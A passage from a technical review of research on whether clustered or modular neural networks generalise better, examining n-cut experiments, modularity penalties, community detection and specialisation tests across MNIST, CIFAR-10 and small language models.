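We can't attribute the larger gap to the clusters, because the different-class task is much harder to generalise on. We would expect a large difference between the gaps even if neither network had any clusters. In the different-class task, a mistake on either digit nearly always makes the sum wrong, so a network that recognises each digit 97% of the time will get about 94% of the sums right, which is the test accuracy in the table. In the same-class task, the network can use one digit to work out the other if it is unclear, which is probably why its test accuracy is higher than the 98.4%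 of the ordinary MNIST networks.

On Fashion-MNIST, by contrast, the different-class networks have the higher absolute n-cut, but they are still slightly more clusterable relative to their shuffles (0.41 compared with 0.35). Their shuffles score higher on both kinds of images, which suggests that their weights are more even in size and therefore harder to divide into groups. This makes relative clusterability the better test of the hypothesis, but the difference on Fashion-MNIST is small. Across all four rows, the gap and the n-cut have no consistent relationship.

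The n-cut also doesn't show whether the groups match the left and right images. That would require a test of functional specialisation. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) ran such a test on perceptrons trained on ordinary MNIST. They used each network's weights to divide its units into 16 groups, then removed the part of a group that lay in one layer and measured the loss of accuracy. For comparison, they removed random sets of the same size from the same layer. The groups were unusually important more often than chance would predict, but removing them did not reduce accuracy on particular digits more than removing random units did. So the clusters in these perceptrons seem to have functions, but they don't seem to recognise one digit each.

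Even when a task has completely separate parts, ordinary training may not separate them in the network. *Neural Sculpting* describes perceptrons that learned a logical function with four inputs and four outputs, where the first two outputs depend only on the first two inputs and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. The paper measures how strongly an input is connected to an output by multiplying the absolute weights along each path between them and adding up the products. In networks with one hidden layer, connections between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than those between related ones. Networks with two or three hidden layers didn't show this difference, although they also answered every case correctly. Pruning restored the separation. This agrees with the composite-digit results, where pruning increased the different-class networks' advantage over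 their shuffles from 0.44 to 0.72.

A simple test of distribution shift would be to train networks to add some pairs of digits in composite images, then check whether networks with clearer clusters add pairs left out of training more accurately. Filan and colleagues chose the digits at random in both training and test images, so nearly every pair in the test set would also have occurred in training.

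### Stacked images in convolutional networks

Filan and colleagues gave small convolutional networks the two images in separate input channels, like the colour channels of a photograph, instead of side by side. Convolutional networks process a pattern similarly wherever it appears in a channel, so they are less suited to processing the left and right halves of an image separately.

The different-class networks were again more clusterable, but only slightly. Before pruning, their n-cut averaged 10.55 on MNIST and 10.52 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 10.70 for the same-class networks on both datasets. Only four of the ten different-class networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles, and after pruning none did. As with the perceptrons, the harder task had the larger gap, at 6.5 points compared with 0.1 on MNIST.

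The effect may be small partly because the graph leaves out a convolutional network's input, so it doesn't record which image each first-layer filter responds to. Two groups of filters that each respond to a different image would look separate only if they also had weak connections to the same units in later layers.

### Mixtures of digits and lines

Clusters might also form because different regions of a network handle different kinds of input. To test this, Filan and colleagues combined MNIST with images of white vertical lines on a black background, where the network has to count the lines. In the overlapping mixture, every class contains both digits and lines. In the separate mixture, lines make up classes 0 to 4 and digits make up classes 5 to 9. If the hypothesis were right, networks trained on a mixture should have lower n-cuts than networks trained on either kind of image alone.

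| Training images | N-cut | Gap (points) | N-cut with dropout | Gap with dropout (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.88 | 1.6 | 8.35 | −1.2 |
| Lines | 7.36 | 0.0 | 6.85 | 61.6 |
| Overlapping mixture | 7.96 | 0.9 | 6.93 | 23.6 |
| Separate mixture | 8.26 | 0.6 | 7.78 | 9.0 |

Instead, the mixtures' n-cuts all fell between those for digits and lines. The researchers warn that the lines are very artificial, which matters because the earlier paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, had a different result for photographs. With four groups, its n-cut was 2.00 for MNIST and 2.06 for CIFAR-10, but 1.82 for their overlapping mixture and 1.59 for the separate one. These results do fit the hypothesis, and the paper concluded that the evidence was ambiguous. The 2021 paper includes only the mixtures with lines, so it makes the case against the hypothesis look stronger than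 it is.

The photograph mixtures don't support a link between n-cut and gap either. Their gaps, 10.8 and 15.4 points, lie between MNIST's 1.6 and CIFAR-10's 23.5, even though their n-cuts are lower than those of both datasets. The gap seems to depend mostly on how hard the images are.

The network trained with dropout on lines alone has the lowest n-cut in the table, 6.85. Its training accuracy is 91.2%, but its test accuracy is only 29.6%. Networks trained on the same task without dropout classified every test image correctly. Filan and colleagues suggest that dropout increased overfitting, which would be surprising because dropout is designed to reduce it.

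Dropout may also explain the gap. As in the earlier experiments, it was probably on when training accuracy was measured but off for testing. The software rescales the signals to compensate, but in a ReLU network this doesn't fully restore their usual strength. Counting lines may depend on the overall strength of the signals, so a small change could push many of the counts into the wrong class. The gap would then have little to do with overfitting. Measuring training accuracy with dropout off would show whether this explanation is right.

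The overlapping mixture shows that the problem is specific to lines. If half its images are digits and half are lines, a network that did as well on each as the separately trained networks would have a test accuracy of 63.8%, the average of 97.9% and 29.6%. The actual accuracy is 63.7%. Whatever the cause, these networks lost a lot of accuracy on new images despite their low n-cut.

### Learning many polynomials at once

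The polynomial task mentioned earlier is another attempt to encourage a division of labour. The inputs $x$ and $y$ come from a standard normal distribution. The nine possible terms are the products of 1, $x$ or $x^2$ with 1, $y$ or $y^2$, and each polynomial is the sum of a subset of them, which gives $2^9=512$ polynomials. Each of the eight non-constant terms appears in half of the polynomials, so a network could compute the terms in different places and add them up at the output.

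The networks were more clusterable than their shuffles. Without regularisation, the pruned networks' average n-cut was 1.29 below that of their shuffles, a difference more than four times as large as for MNIST. They had practically no in-distribution gap, with a mean squared error of 0.025 on training data and 0.024 on test data. The memorising networks were also clusterable, but they could not generalise at all.

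The n-cut again does not show whether the groups correspond to terms. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) addresses a similar question more directly. It trains a perceptron with three hidden layers on five related calculations on two numbers: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. The researchers turned off individual weights and measured how the answers to each calculation changed. They found that sparse training produces sets of weights that matter mainly for particular calculations. However, they grouped the weights by their effects, so the weights in a set may not form a cluster.

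For polynomials, we can also work out the effect of one kind of distribution shift without an experiment. Along any straight line from the origin, a ReLU network's output eventually changes linearly with distance, but the term $x^2y^2$ grows with the fourth power of distance unless $x$ or $y$ is zero. The network's error must therefore grow without limit as the inputs move away from the training data, however its units are grouped.

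## Networks made clusterable on purpose

The experiments so far compared networks that differed in training data, dropout or pruning, each of which changes many things about a network at once. Some researchers have instead trained networks specifically to be clusterable. If clusters help a network generalise, these networks should have smaller generalisation gaps than networks trained the same way but not encouraged to form clusters. Comparing them gives better evidence about cause than a correlation does, provided that encouraging clusters doesn't change something else that affects the gap.

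### Starting with clustered weights

The simplest method, from Filan and colleagues, changes only a network's initial weights. It randomly assigns each hidden unit one of $c$ tags, then multiplies each weight between units with different tags by a number $\beta$ below 1, and each weight between units with the same tag by $1+(1-\beta)(c-1)$. Training then goes on as usual.

The second factor keeps the average size of the weights the same. Two units share a tag with probability $1/c$, so the average factor is

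$$\frac{1}{c}\bigl[1+(1-\beta)(c-1)\bigr]+\frac{c-1}{c}\,\beta=1.$$

With $c=10$ and $\beta=0.6$, the factors are 4.6 within a tag and 0.6 between tags. A tenth of the weights between hidden layers connect units with the same tag, but they make up 46% of the total weight at the start.

In pruned MNIST perceptrons, this lowered the n-cut from 8.88 to 5.75. The share of edge weight leaving a typical group fell from 74% to 48%, so more than half stays inside the group, unlike in any of the ordinary MNIST perceptrons. Test accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 98.3%.

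Training evidently didn't erase the initial clusters, and pruning probably helped to preserve them. Pruning removes the smallest weights, and the weights within a tag start out almost eight times as large on average as the others. It also keeps a tenth of the weights, which happens to be the share that lies within a tag. The final clusters may therefore be mostly left over from the initial weights rather than learned for recognising digits. This makes the experiment a good test of whether a low n-cut is useful in itself, but a poor test of whether clusters are useful when a network forms them in response to its task.

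The in-distribution gap between training and test accuracy hardly changed. It was 1.6 points without the clustered start and at most 1.7 points with it, since training accuracy can't exceed 100%. The gap with the clustered start was probably close to 1.7 points, because these perceptrons normally fit the MNIST training images perfectly. However, MNIST leaves little room for improvement, so these results could easily fail to show a modest benefit that would appear on harder images.

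The method changes the distribution of the weights' sizes as well as their arrangement. It preserves their average size but multiplies their average square by $0.1\times4.6^2+0.9\times0.6^2=2.44$. In a ReLU network, this strengthens the signals by a factor of about 1.6 at each matrix between hidden layers, or nearly four across all three. Training a second set of networks from the same enlarged and reduced weights, shuffled within each matrix, could separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the stronger signals. Test accuracy is almost unchanged, so the stronger signals don't seem to matter much on ordinary digits, but they might on shifted ones.

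In convolutional networks, including the VGGs, the clustered start had only a weak effect on clusterability.

### Penalising an eigenvalue

Filan and colleagues also tried encouraging clusterability throughout training. The n-cut is awkward to penalise directly because it depends on a division into groups that can change abruptly. They instead penalised the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, $\lambda_k$, which usually changes smoothly with the weights.

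The sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues is a lower bound on the n-cut, and none of them is negative, so a high $\lambda_k$ rules out a low n-cut. If $\lambda_k$ is low, so are the eigenvalues before it, and the bound permits a low n-cut. The higher-order Cheeger inequality is a partial converse. It shows that a good division into $k$ groups must exist if $\lambda_k$ is small enough, although the guarantee is loose.

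To train with this penalty, we need to know how $\lambda_k$ responds to each weight. Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight of the edge between units $i$ and $j$, and let $u$ be the eigenvector, scaled so that the sum of each unit's degree times $u_i^2$ is 1. When the eigenvalue is distinct from its neighbours, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial\lambda_k}{\partial a_{ij}}=(u_i-u_j)^2-\lambda_k\,(u_i^2+u_j^2).$$

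The first term is large when the two units have very different entries in the eigenvector, which usually means they belong to different groups. In the small example network, whose second eigenvalue is 0.2, the derivative is 0.9 for each crosswise edge and −0.1 for each matched edge. A training step that lowers the eigenvalue therefore shrinks the crosswise weights nine times as fast as it strengthens the matched ones. The graph uses absolute weights, so the training algorithm multiplies the derivative by the sign of the connection before adding it to the gradient from the ordinary loss.

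A ReLU network could reduce this penalty just by rescaling its weights, without becoming more modular, so Filan and colleagues normalise the weights.

They tested the penalty on the small perceptrons that classify 7 × 7 pixel digits. These have 251 units, about a seventh as many as the standard MLP. The computation needed for a full eigenvalue calculation grows roughly with the cube of the number of units, so the standard MLP would need several hundred times as much.

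| Method | Images | N-cut without | N-cut with | Test accuracy without | Test accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered initial weights | MNIST | 8.88 | 5.75 | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Eigenvalue penalty | MNIST, 7 × 7 pixels | 7.11 | 5.51 | 93.4% | 89.6% |

All these networks were pruned. The eigenvalue penalty raised the test error from 6.6% to 10.4%, which seems inconsistent with the abstract's "little reduction in accuracy", though that description fits the clustered initialisation well. Training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, so the in-distribution gap again barely changed. The penalty seems to have made the digits harder to fit, perhaps because a network with so few units needs the connections between groups.

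Slightly earlier, Tam and Dunson (2020) penalised the second eigenvalue of the ordinary Laplacian, $D-A$, in *Fiedler Regularization*, again using absolute weights. They prove that this eigenvalue is a concave function of the sizes of the weights. A concave penalty tends to remove some connections completely rather than shrink all of them a little. The journal version, *Spectral Gap Regularization of Neural Networks* (2023), describes faster ways to compute the penalty.

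This penalty on the ordinary Laplacian's eigenvalues also penalises large weights, because halving every weight halves the eigenvalues. Smaller weights can affect generalisation for reasons unrelated to clustering. The second eigenvalue also reflects only how easily the network splits in two, and in deep perceptrons that split probably just follows the order of the layers. Better test accuracy with this method would therefore be weak evidence that clusters had helped.

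### Penalising weight between groups

Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, use a more direct penalty. They choose the groups early in training and then push the weights to fit them. The method has three steps:

1. Train the network normally for one epoch.
2. Divide the units on each side of one weight matrix into $k$ groups, using a version of spectral clustering for a single layer.
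3. Train for ten more epochs with a penalty on weights that connect different groups.

Their score is the fraction of the matrix's weight that lies inside groups. The version in the 2025 paper, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, uses squared weights:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same group}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}.$$

$C$ is 1 if no weight crosses between groups, and about $1/k$ for a random division into equal groups. Unlike with the n-cut, a higher score means more clusterable. (The 2024 paper doesn't square the weights and confusingly calls the score "enmeshment", although a high value means that the groups are barely enmeshed.)

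The 2024 experiments used four groups and a penalty weight of 20. The MNIST perceptron has two hidden layers of 64 units, and the CIFAR-10 network has one 16-channel convolutional layer followed by fully connected layers. Golechha and colleagues report a score of 0.99, with performance similar to that of the original networks.

A score this high suggests an almost complete separation, but it applies to only one matrix. The clustered layer shown for CIFAR-10 connects two sets of 64 units and has 4,096 of the network's about 267,000 weights, or 1.5%. A matrix of that size would have 7.5% of the weights in the MNIST perceptron. Even if one such matrix were perfectly divided, the n-cut of the whole network could still be high.

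Squaring the weights can also make a network look more clustered than it is. In Golechha and colleagues' 2025 experiments, two epochs of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained network) raised the score of Pythia-70m, a small language model, from 0.24 to 0.97 with four groups. If all weights inside groups had one size and all weights between groups had another, a squared score of 0.97 would mean the inside weights were about ten times as large. But three quarters of the weights run between groups, so these would still make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight. That is down from three quarters, but the groups would still be far from independent.

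### Whether ordinary networks have clusters

Before adding the penalty, Golechha and colleagues found that an ordinary network divided into two groups scored only about 0.6 for clusterability, compared with 0.5 for a random division. They concluded that pre-trained networks are highly enmeshed. With more groups, Pythia-70m scored no better than chance.

| Groups | Random division | Pythia-70m before fine-tuning | After two epochs with the penalty |
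|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

This is compatible with the finding that nearly all pruned perceptrons were more clusterable than their shuffles, because that finding concerns relative clusterability. Most of each group's edge weight in those perceptrons still left the group, so they were highly enmeshed too. Golechha and colleagues compare their scores with a random division of the units, not with shuffled weights, so their results provide little evidence about relative clusterability.

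The scores also come from different graphs. A group in the whole-network graph can include units from several neighbouring layers, so more of the edge weight can fall within the group. A single matrix scores high only if particular inputs connect mainly to particular outputs.

The clustering algorithm may also understate the scores of ordinary networks. As published, it groups the inputs and the outputs in two separate runs of k-means. Each run numbers its groups arbitrarily, so group 1 of the inputs may belong with group 3 of the outputs. In the small example network, correctly matched groups contain 90% of the absolute weight, but swapping the numbers of the two output groups lowers this to 10%. If the researchers' code doesn't match the groups afterwards, even a cleanly divided matrix would score about $1/k$ on average, which is close to the Pythia scores for four and eight groups. The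 later scores wouldn't be affected in the same way, because the penalty moves the weights into whichever groups the algorithm has chosen.

### From specialised parts to smaller circuits

Golechha and colleagues originally claimed that their method produces "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A circuit here is the set of weights left after an automatic procedure removes those not needed to recognise a given class. Different and disjoint circuits would mean that the groups had specialised, which we would want if separate parts are to be useful in new situations.

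The clustered networks had smaller circuits for every class in both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and the evidence for this is fairly direct. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the unclustered network had 61% more weights on average than those in the clustered network. On MNIST, the published figures for the ten digits range from 8% to 68% more and average about 38%.

To test specialisation, the researchers switched off one group at a time, or all groups but one, and measured accuracy on each class. They read the results as showing that single groups had learned nearly complete circuits for various classes. The first version of the 2025 paper, from February, still claimed that the circuits were different and disjoint. The third version, from 25 July 2025, claimed that clustering makes circuits smaller without making groups more specialised. The next day, Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper, saying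 that some of their interpretations had been incorrect and that the techniques "did not scale well".

Results from their language models fit the later claim better. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly, switched on only one of its four modules at a time, and counted how many modules failed. In the model trained without the penalty, all four failed on about 30% of the questions, compared with about 1% in the modular model. They describe the 30% as needing all four modules, but the test only shows that no single module was enough, so two might have been. In the modular model, three of the four modules could each answer many of the same questions alone, which looks more like redundancy than specialisation.

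Redundancy might help under distribution shift if the shift disrupted one module and left the others working. But modules that do the same job may also fail on the same inputs. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, because it only includes questions the whole model already gets right.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also reports that penalties on clusterability fail to produce modules with meaningful roles, and it finds that they damage accuracy. Golechha and colleagues had reported no loss of overall performance in the networks they studied, although they expected the trade-off to get harder with larger models and more difficult tasks.

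### Accuracy on new and shifted data

The published accuracies from the 2024 experiments don't show whether the penalty affects generalisation. Golechha and colleagues mention a CIFAR-10 network with over 95% accuracy on every class, but don't say whether they measured this on training or test images. A network with a single small convolutional layer would normally do much worse on new photographs, so the figure is probably for training images. If so, it shows that a clustered network can still fit its training set, but not how large the in-distribution gap is.

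The 2025 paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect simpler functions, which might generalise better. A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function on each one. In the February version, Golechha and colleagues argue that splitting a layer into modules greatly reduces the maximum number of regions. They reach this result by adding the modules' counts, but the counts should be multiplied, because regions of different modules can overlap in any combination. For example, suppose one module has two units that switch on at different values of $x$, and another has two that switch on at different values of $y$. Each module divides its own input into three intervals, so together they divide the plane into nine regions, whereas adding would give six. Removing connections limits what a network can compute, but this argument doesn't show how much simpler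 its functions become.

Another of their experiments suggests that clusters may not change the function much. They trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It saw 30% of the possible sums during training. The modular version represented the numbers with frequencies very similar to those other researchers had found in ordinary transformers, and Golechha and colleagues conclude that it had learned the same algorithm. Two networks that use the same algorithm should give mostly the same answers to new sums, however their weights are grouped.

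Neither Filan and colleagues nor Golechha and colleagues tested their clustered networks on shifted data, so the ID–OOD gap of these networks is unknown. We can't infer it from their nearly constant in-distribution gap. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), covered in a later section, reports such a test for a penalty inspired by noise in biological neurons.

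Perceptrons with clustered initial weights would be especially suitable for testing whether clustering helps networks generalise under distribution shift. Their n-cut is much lower than that of ordinary perceptrons, but their accuracy on clean digits is almost the same, so better learning of the original task couldn't explain a difference on shifted digits. Researchers would need to train three sets of networks, starting from ordinary weights, clustered weights, and clustered weights shuffled within each matrix. If only the clustered set kept more of its accuracy on shifted digits, that would be good evidence that the arrangement of the weights caused the difference.

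## Other ways of grouping units, and their link to test error

The n-cut groups units joined by strong connections. Two units in the same layer of an MLP aren't connected to each other, so they can share a group only through units in neighbouring layers. Other researchers group units by which units they connect to, or by how they respond to images. A link between clusters and generalisation might appear under one of these definitions even though none appears with n-cuts.

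### Units with similar connections

*Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) puts two units of a layer in the same group, or community, when they connect to the same units in the layers before and after. Filan and colleagues credit this research with relating modules to generalisation error.

The method first turns the weights into connections that are either present or absent. A connection is present if the absolute value of its weight reaches a threshold, $\xi$. Each community $c$ then has three kinds of parameter: $\pi_c$ is its share of the layer's units, $\tau_{c,i}$ is the probability that a connection into the community comes from unit $i$ of the previous layer, and $\tau'_{c,j}$ is the probability that a connection out of it goes to unit $j$ of the next layer. The probability that unit $k$ belongs to community $c$ is

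$$q_{k,c}\propto\pi_c\prod_i\tau_{c,i}^{A_{ik}}\prod_j\tau_{c,j}'^{\,B_{kj}},$$

scaled so that the probabilities for each unit add up to 1. $A_{ik}$ is 1 if unit $k$ has a connection from unit $i$ and 0 if not, and $B_{kj}$ does the same for outgoing connections.

Suppose one community gets 45% of its connections from each of inputs 1 and 2 and 5% from each of inputs 3 and 4, while an equally large community has the reverse pattern. If we ignore outgoing connections, a unit connected to inputs 1 and 2 belongs to the first community with probability $0.45^2/(0.45^2+0.05^2)$, or about 99%. In practice, both the patterns and the memberships are unknown, so the algorithm starts from random values and alternates between estimating each from the other.

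Watanabe and colleagues score the result by computing Newman's $Q$ on a new graph, where the weight of the edge between two units is the number of units that connect to both. $Q$ is high when units share many neighbours with units in their own community and few with units in others.

### Modularity and test error

The main experiment used artificial data whose correct solution has three separate parts. The 15 inputs form three sets of five, and each set determines five of the 15 outputs through its own small random network. Watanabe and colleagues used an L1 penalty to train 300 perceptrons, each with one hidden layer of 15 units, on 500 examples. They measured the mean squared error on 500 new examples, and repeated the experiment with several penalties and thresholds. In most settings, networks with higher $Q$ tended to have lower test error, with correlations from −0.24 to −0.61. In one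 setting the correlation was 0.04.

$Q$ accounts for at most about 37% of the variation in test error. This comparison is between networks trained in the same way, unlike the comparisons of average n-cuts in earlier sections. However, the data make a link between $Q$ and test error almost certain, because a connection from one set of inputs to another set's outputs can only add error. A network therefore has to separate the three parts to be accurate.

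The researchers then made the sets of inputs depend on each other. They mixed each input in the second and third sets with the matching input in the first set, which had a share of $\alpha$ in the mixture. The middle column below is calculated from this definition.

| $\alpha$ | Correlation with the matching input | Correlation between $Q$ and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.72 |
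| 0.3 | 0.39 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | −0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | −0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The link holds under a fair amount of dependence between the inputs but disappears when they are nearly copies of each other. Watanabe and colleagues explain that an accurate network then no longer has to separate the sets, because it can get much the same information from any of them.

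Their only test on real data found no evidence of the link. They used 24 statistics about Japanese municipalities, such as population and number of households, to predict 18 others, with 952 municipalities for training and 953 for testing. Across 300 networks, the correlation between $Q$ and test error was −0.028 (95% confidence interval about −0.14 to 0.09), so a strong link is unlikely for this task. MNIST is probably more like the municipality data than the artificial data, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and every digit depends on pixels across the image.

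These results also concern test error rather than the in-distribution gap. A network that gets stuck during training will have a high error on both training and test examples, so $Q$ may partly measure how well training went. The training and test data always came from the same distribution, so the correlations are not evidence about distribution shift.

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) examined what the communities do in a follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*. To find a community's effect on an output, they replaced the activity of each of its units with that unit's average over the training data and measured how much the output changed. One dataset resembled MNIST, with noisy 20 × 20 pixel drawings of ten shapes. In the first hidden layer, each community used a particular region of the image. For example, one used the area near the top of the heart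 shape and helped to recognise hearts and diamonds. Several communities had similar roles, though, which made it hard to say what each was for. The follow-up doesn't relate $Q$ to error, and it again assumes a single distribution for training and testing.

### Units with similar activity or effects

Lange and colleagues, whose 2022 results on dropout were mentioned earlier, grouped the units of MNIST perceptrons by function instead of by weights. They distinguish upstream similarity (how similarly units respond to the network's inputs) from downstream similarity (how similarly units affect its outputs), and measure each in two ways.

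| Measure | Type | Two units are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | their activity varies together across images |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | the same small changes to the pixels affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | small changes in their activity affect the outputs in the same way |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | the effect of one on the network's loss depends on the activity of the other |

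For example, if $h_i(x_n)$ is the activity of unit $i$ on image $n$ of $N$, and $\bar h_i$ is its average, the covariance measure is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{N-1}\left|\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(h_i(x_n)-\bar h_i\bigr)\bigl(h_j(x_n)-\bar h_j\bigr)\right|.$$

The absolute value means that two units also count as similar if one is active whenever the other is inactive. Each measure has a second version that corrects for how much individual units vary, making eight measures in total. The researchers treat the similarities within a hidden layer as edge weights and search for the grouping with the highest $Q$.

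In the first version of the study, Lange and colleagues trained 270 perceptrons with two hidden layers of 64 units, nine for each of 30 settings of L1, L2 or dropout. They discarded 21 networks with test accuracy below 80%. The published version added wider and deeper networks.

Dropout raised modularity but hardly changed the number of clusters. Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower modularity by spreading each function over many units. They conclude that dropout makes the units in each cluster near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout lowers the n-cut. In wider networks, the effect of dropout was much smaller relative to that of the other methods.

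This kind of modularity gives little reason to expect better accuracy on shifted data. A spare copy of a unit helps when the original is removed, but noise in an image should affect both copies in nearly the same way.

Surprisingly, upstream and downstream measures gave very different clusters for the same layer of a network. Measures of the same type mostly agreed. Training brought the two types only slightly closer together, so it doesn't seem to make units that respond to the same things also do the same job. The conclusions of a study relating modularity to generalisation could therefore depend on which type of measure it uses.

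Lange and colleagues don't relate modularity to test accuracy in their main results. They leave to future work whether maximising $Q$ during training would improve performance. They also cite earlier studies that found that networks with separate internal representations of separate features, an upstream form of modularity, don't necessarily generalise better to new tasks.

### Clusters that change with the images

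Lange and colleagues calculated all their similarities from ordinary MNIST test images. With their method, unlike with the n-cut, the same network could have different clusters on different images, because the activity of its units would change.

For example, suppose a network takes four pixels as input, each either 0 or 1, and has four hidden units, H1 to H4. Each unit copies one pixel, and the network has to output the sum of the pixels. In the original images, pixels 1 and 2 always match and so do pixels 3 and 4, but the two pairs are independent. In the shifted images, pixel 1 matches pixel 3 and pixel 2 matches pixel 4.

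Two networks solve the original task perfectly. Network A adds all four units. Network B ignores H2 and H4 and doubles the other two, which works as long as each ignored pixel matches the one before it. The table uses correlation for the upstream clusters and output sensitivity for the downstream ones.

| | Original images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream clusters, both networks | H1 with H2, H3 with H4 | H1 with H3, H2 with H4 |
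| $Q$ of the original upstream clusters | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Downstream clusters, network A | all four together | all four together |
| Downstream clusters, network B | H1 with H3, others unused | H1 with H3, others unused |
| Accuracy of network A | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of network B | 100% | 50% |

Network B fails on the half of the shifted images in which pixels 1 and 2 differ. Yet its upstream clusters match those of the other network both before and after the shift. A change in activity-based clusters therefore shows that the images have changed, but not whether the network still gives correct outputs.

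In this example, the downstream measure does distinguish the networks, even on the original images, because B's outputs don't depend on two of its units. The downstream clusters stay the same under the shift because the outputs depend linearly on the hidden units. In a deeper ReLU network, the images determine which later units are active, so downstream clusters can change too.

### Weights that vary together

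A cluster can also be a group of weights instead of units. In a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, *Analyzing DropConnect Retention Rates and the Block Structure of Parameter Correlation Matrices*, Meurs (2026) trained many copies of the same perceptron and looked for blocks of weights whose values varied together across copies. The networks used DropConnect, which is like dropout but switches off random weights instead of units. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that networks with such blocks should cope better with having weights switched off at random.

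On MNIST, the blocks were stable, and accuracy stayed nearly constant over a wide range of retention rates (the share of weights kept at each step). On CIFAR-10, the blocks faded as Meurs included more copies, which we would expect if they were partly due to chance. Meurs concludes that DropConnect can be effective without such blocks. This is more evidence that good generalisation doesn't require clusters, but it is weak because it comes from a student project about missing weights rather than shifted images.

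### Whether weight clusters do anything

If clusters in the weights affect generalisation, it is presumably because different clusters do different jobs. Hod and colleagues tested this by removing parts of clusters from MNIST perceptrons. They also tested clusters based on activity, where the edge between two units is weighted by the squared rank correlation of their inputs to the ReLU function.

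They compared each set of units with 19 random sets and summarised the results in two ways. The Fisher statistic combines the ranks of all the sets. It averages 0.98 for random sets and rises when unusually many sets rank near the top. The effect measure compares the size of the effect with the average for random sets, and is 1 when they are equal. Each cell in the table gives the Fisher statistic followed by the effect measure, averaged over five networks.

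| Clusters based on | Accuracy lost | Difference between digits | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, whole network | 2.13 / 1.12 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 1.32 / 1.00 |
| Weights, layer by layer | 2.05 / 1.06 | 0.91 / 0.68 | 1.21 / 1.02 |
| Activity, whole network | 1.46 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.65 | 1.34 / 1.02 |
| Activity, layer by layer | 1.69 / 0.93 | 1.03 / 0.69 | 1.36 / 1.03 |

The first column shows the accuracy lost when Hod and colleagues removed a set. A Fisher statistic of 2.13 would result if about two in five sets did more damage than all 19 random sets and the rest were like random ones. The effect measure of 1.12 means removing a typical set lowered accuracy by roughly a quarter more than removing random units did. So some parts of the weight clusters are important, but the average part is only slightly more important than random units. Removing an average part of an activity-based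 cluster did less damage than removing random units.

The second column shows how much the damage varied between digits. It varied less for the clusters than for random sets, which fits the earlier conclusion that the clusters don't recognise one digit each.

For the third column, the researchers used feature visualisation, repeatedly adjusting an image's pixels to maximise the total response of a set of units. If one image can strongly affect the whole set, the units in it probably respond to related features. Clusters produced a stronger total response than random sets more often than chance would predict, but the average difference was tiny.

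The definition of a cluster therefore makes some difference in perceptrons trained on MNIST, where weight clusters did better than activity clusters on importance. The reverse was true in small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, and Hod and colleagues found that neither kind of cluster was clearly better overall.

Redundancy could explain some of the clusters' importance. If a cluster consists of near-copies, removing it removes every copy, while removing random units usually leaves some behind. Hod and colleagues argue against this explanation partly by comparing convolutional networks trained with and without dropout and L2 regularisation. However, their published figures for the unregularised networks are identical for the removal and visualisation tests. At least one set must be a mistake, so this part of their argument is hard to rely on.

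The companion paper, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), concludes that image classifiers are often highly clusterable and locally specialised. Filan was more cautious when summarising this line of research in 2024, adding that not all the groups are important or coherent. The networks that Golechha and colleagues deliberately clustered didn't show more specialisation.

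The clearest specialisation in perceptrons comes from the composite images, where the network has to add two digits. Hod and colleagues measured how the activity of first-layer units varied with each pixel, and found that almost all clusters responded mainly to the left digit or mainly to the right one. Random sets of units showed this less clearly. The result is partly due to how the weight clusters are made, since the graph includes the pixels and the clustering groups strongly connected nodes together. But clusters based on activity showed it too, so training seems to have separated the two digits in the first layer.

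Even complete separation wouldn't make such a network accurate under distribution shift. If we added noise to the left digit only, the units for the right digit would work as before, but the network would get the sum wrong nearly every time it misclassified the left digit.

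## Networks trained on changing goals

The best evidence that modular networks handle new situations better comes from simulated evolution, not from perceptrons trained on MNIST. Simulated evolution starts with a population of random networks, copies the most successful ones with small random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. If researchers change the task partway through, they can count how many generations the networks need to solve the new one.

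### The retina task

Kashtan and Alon introduced the best-known task of this kind in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). The input is a "retina" of eight black or white pixels, four wide and two high. Certain patterns count as objects in the left half, and slightly different ones count in the right. Under one goal, the network must determine whether both halves contain an object (left AND right). Under the other, it must determine whether at least one does (left OR right). The two goals combine the same sub-problems in different ways.

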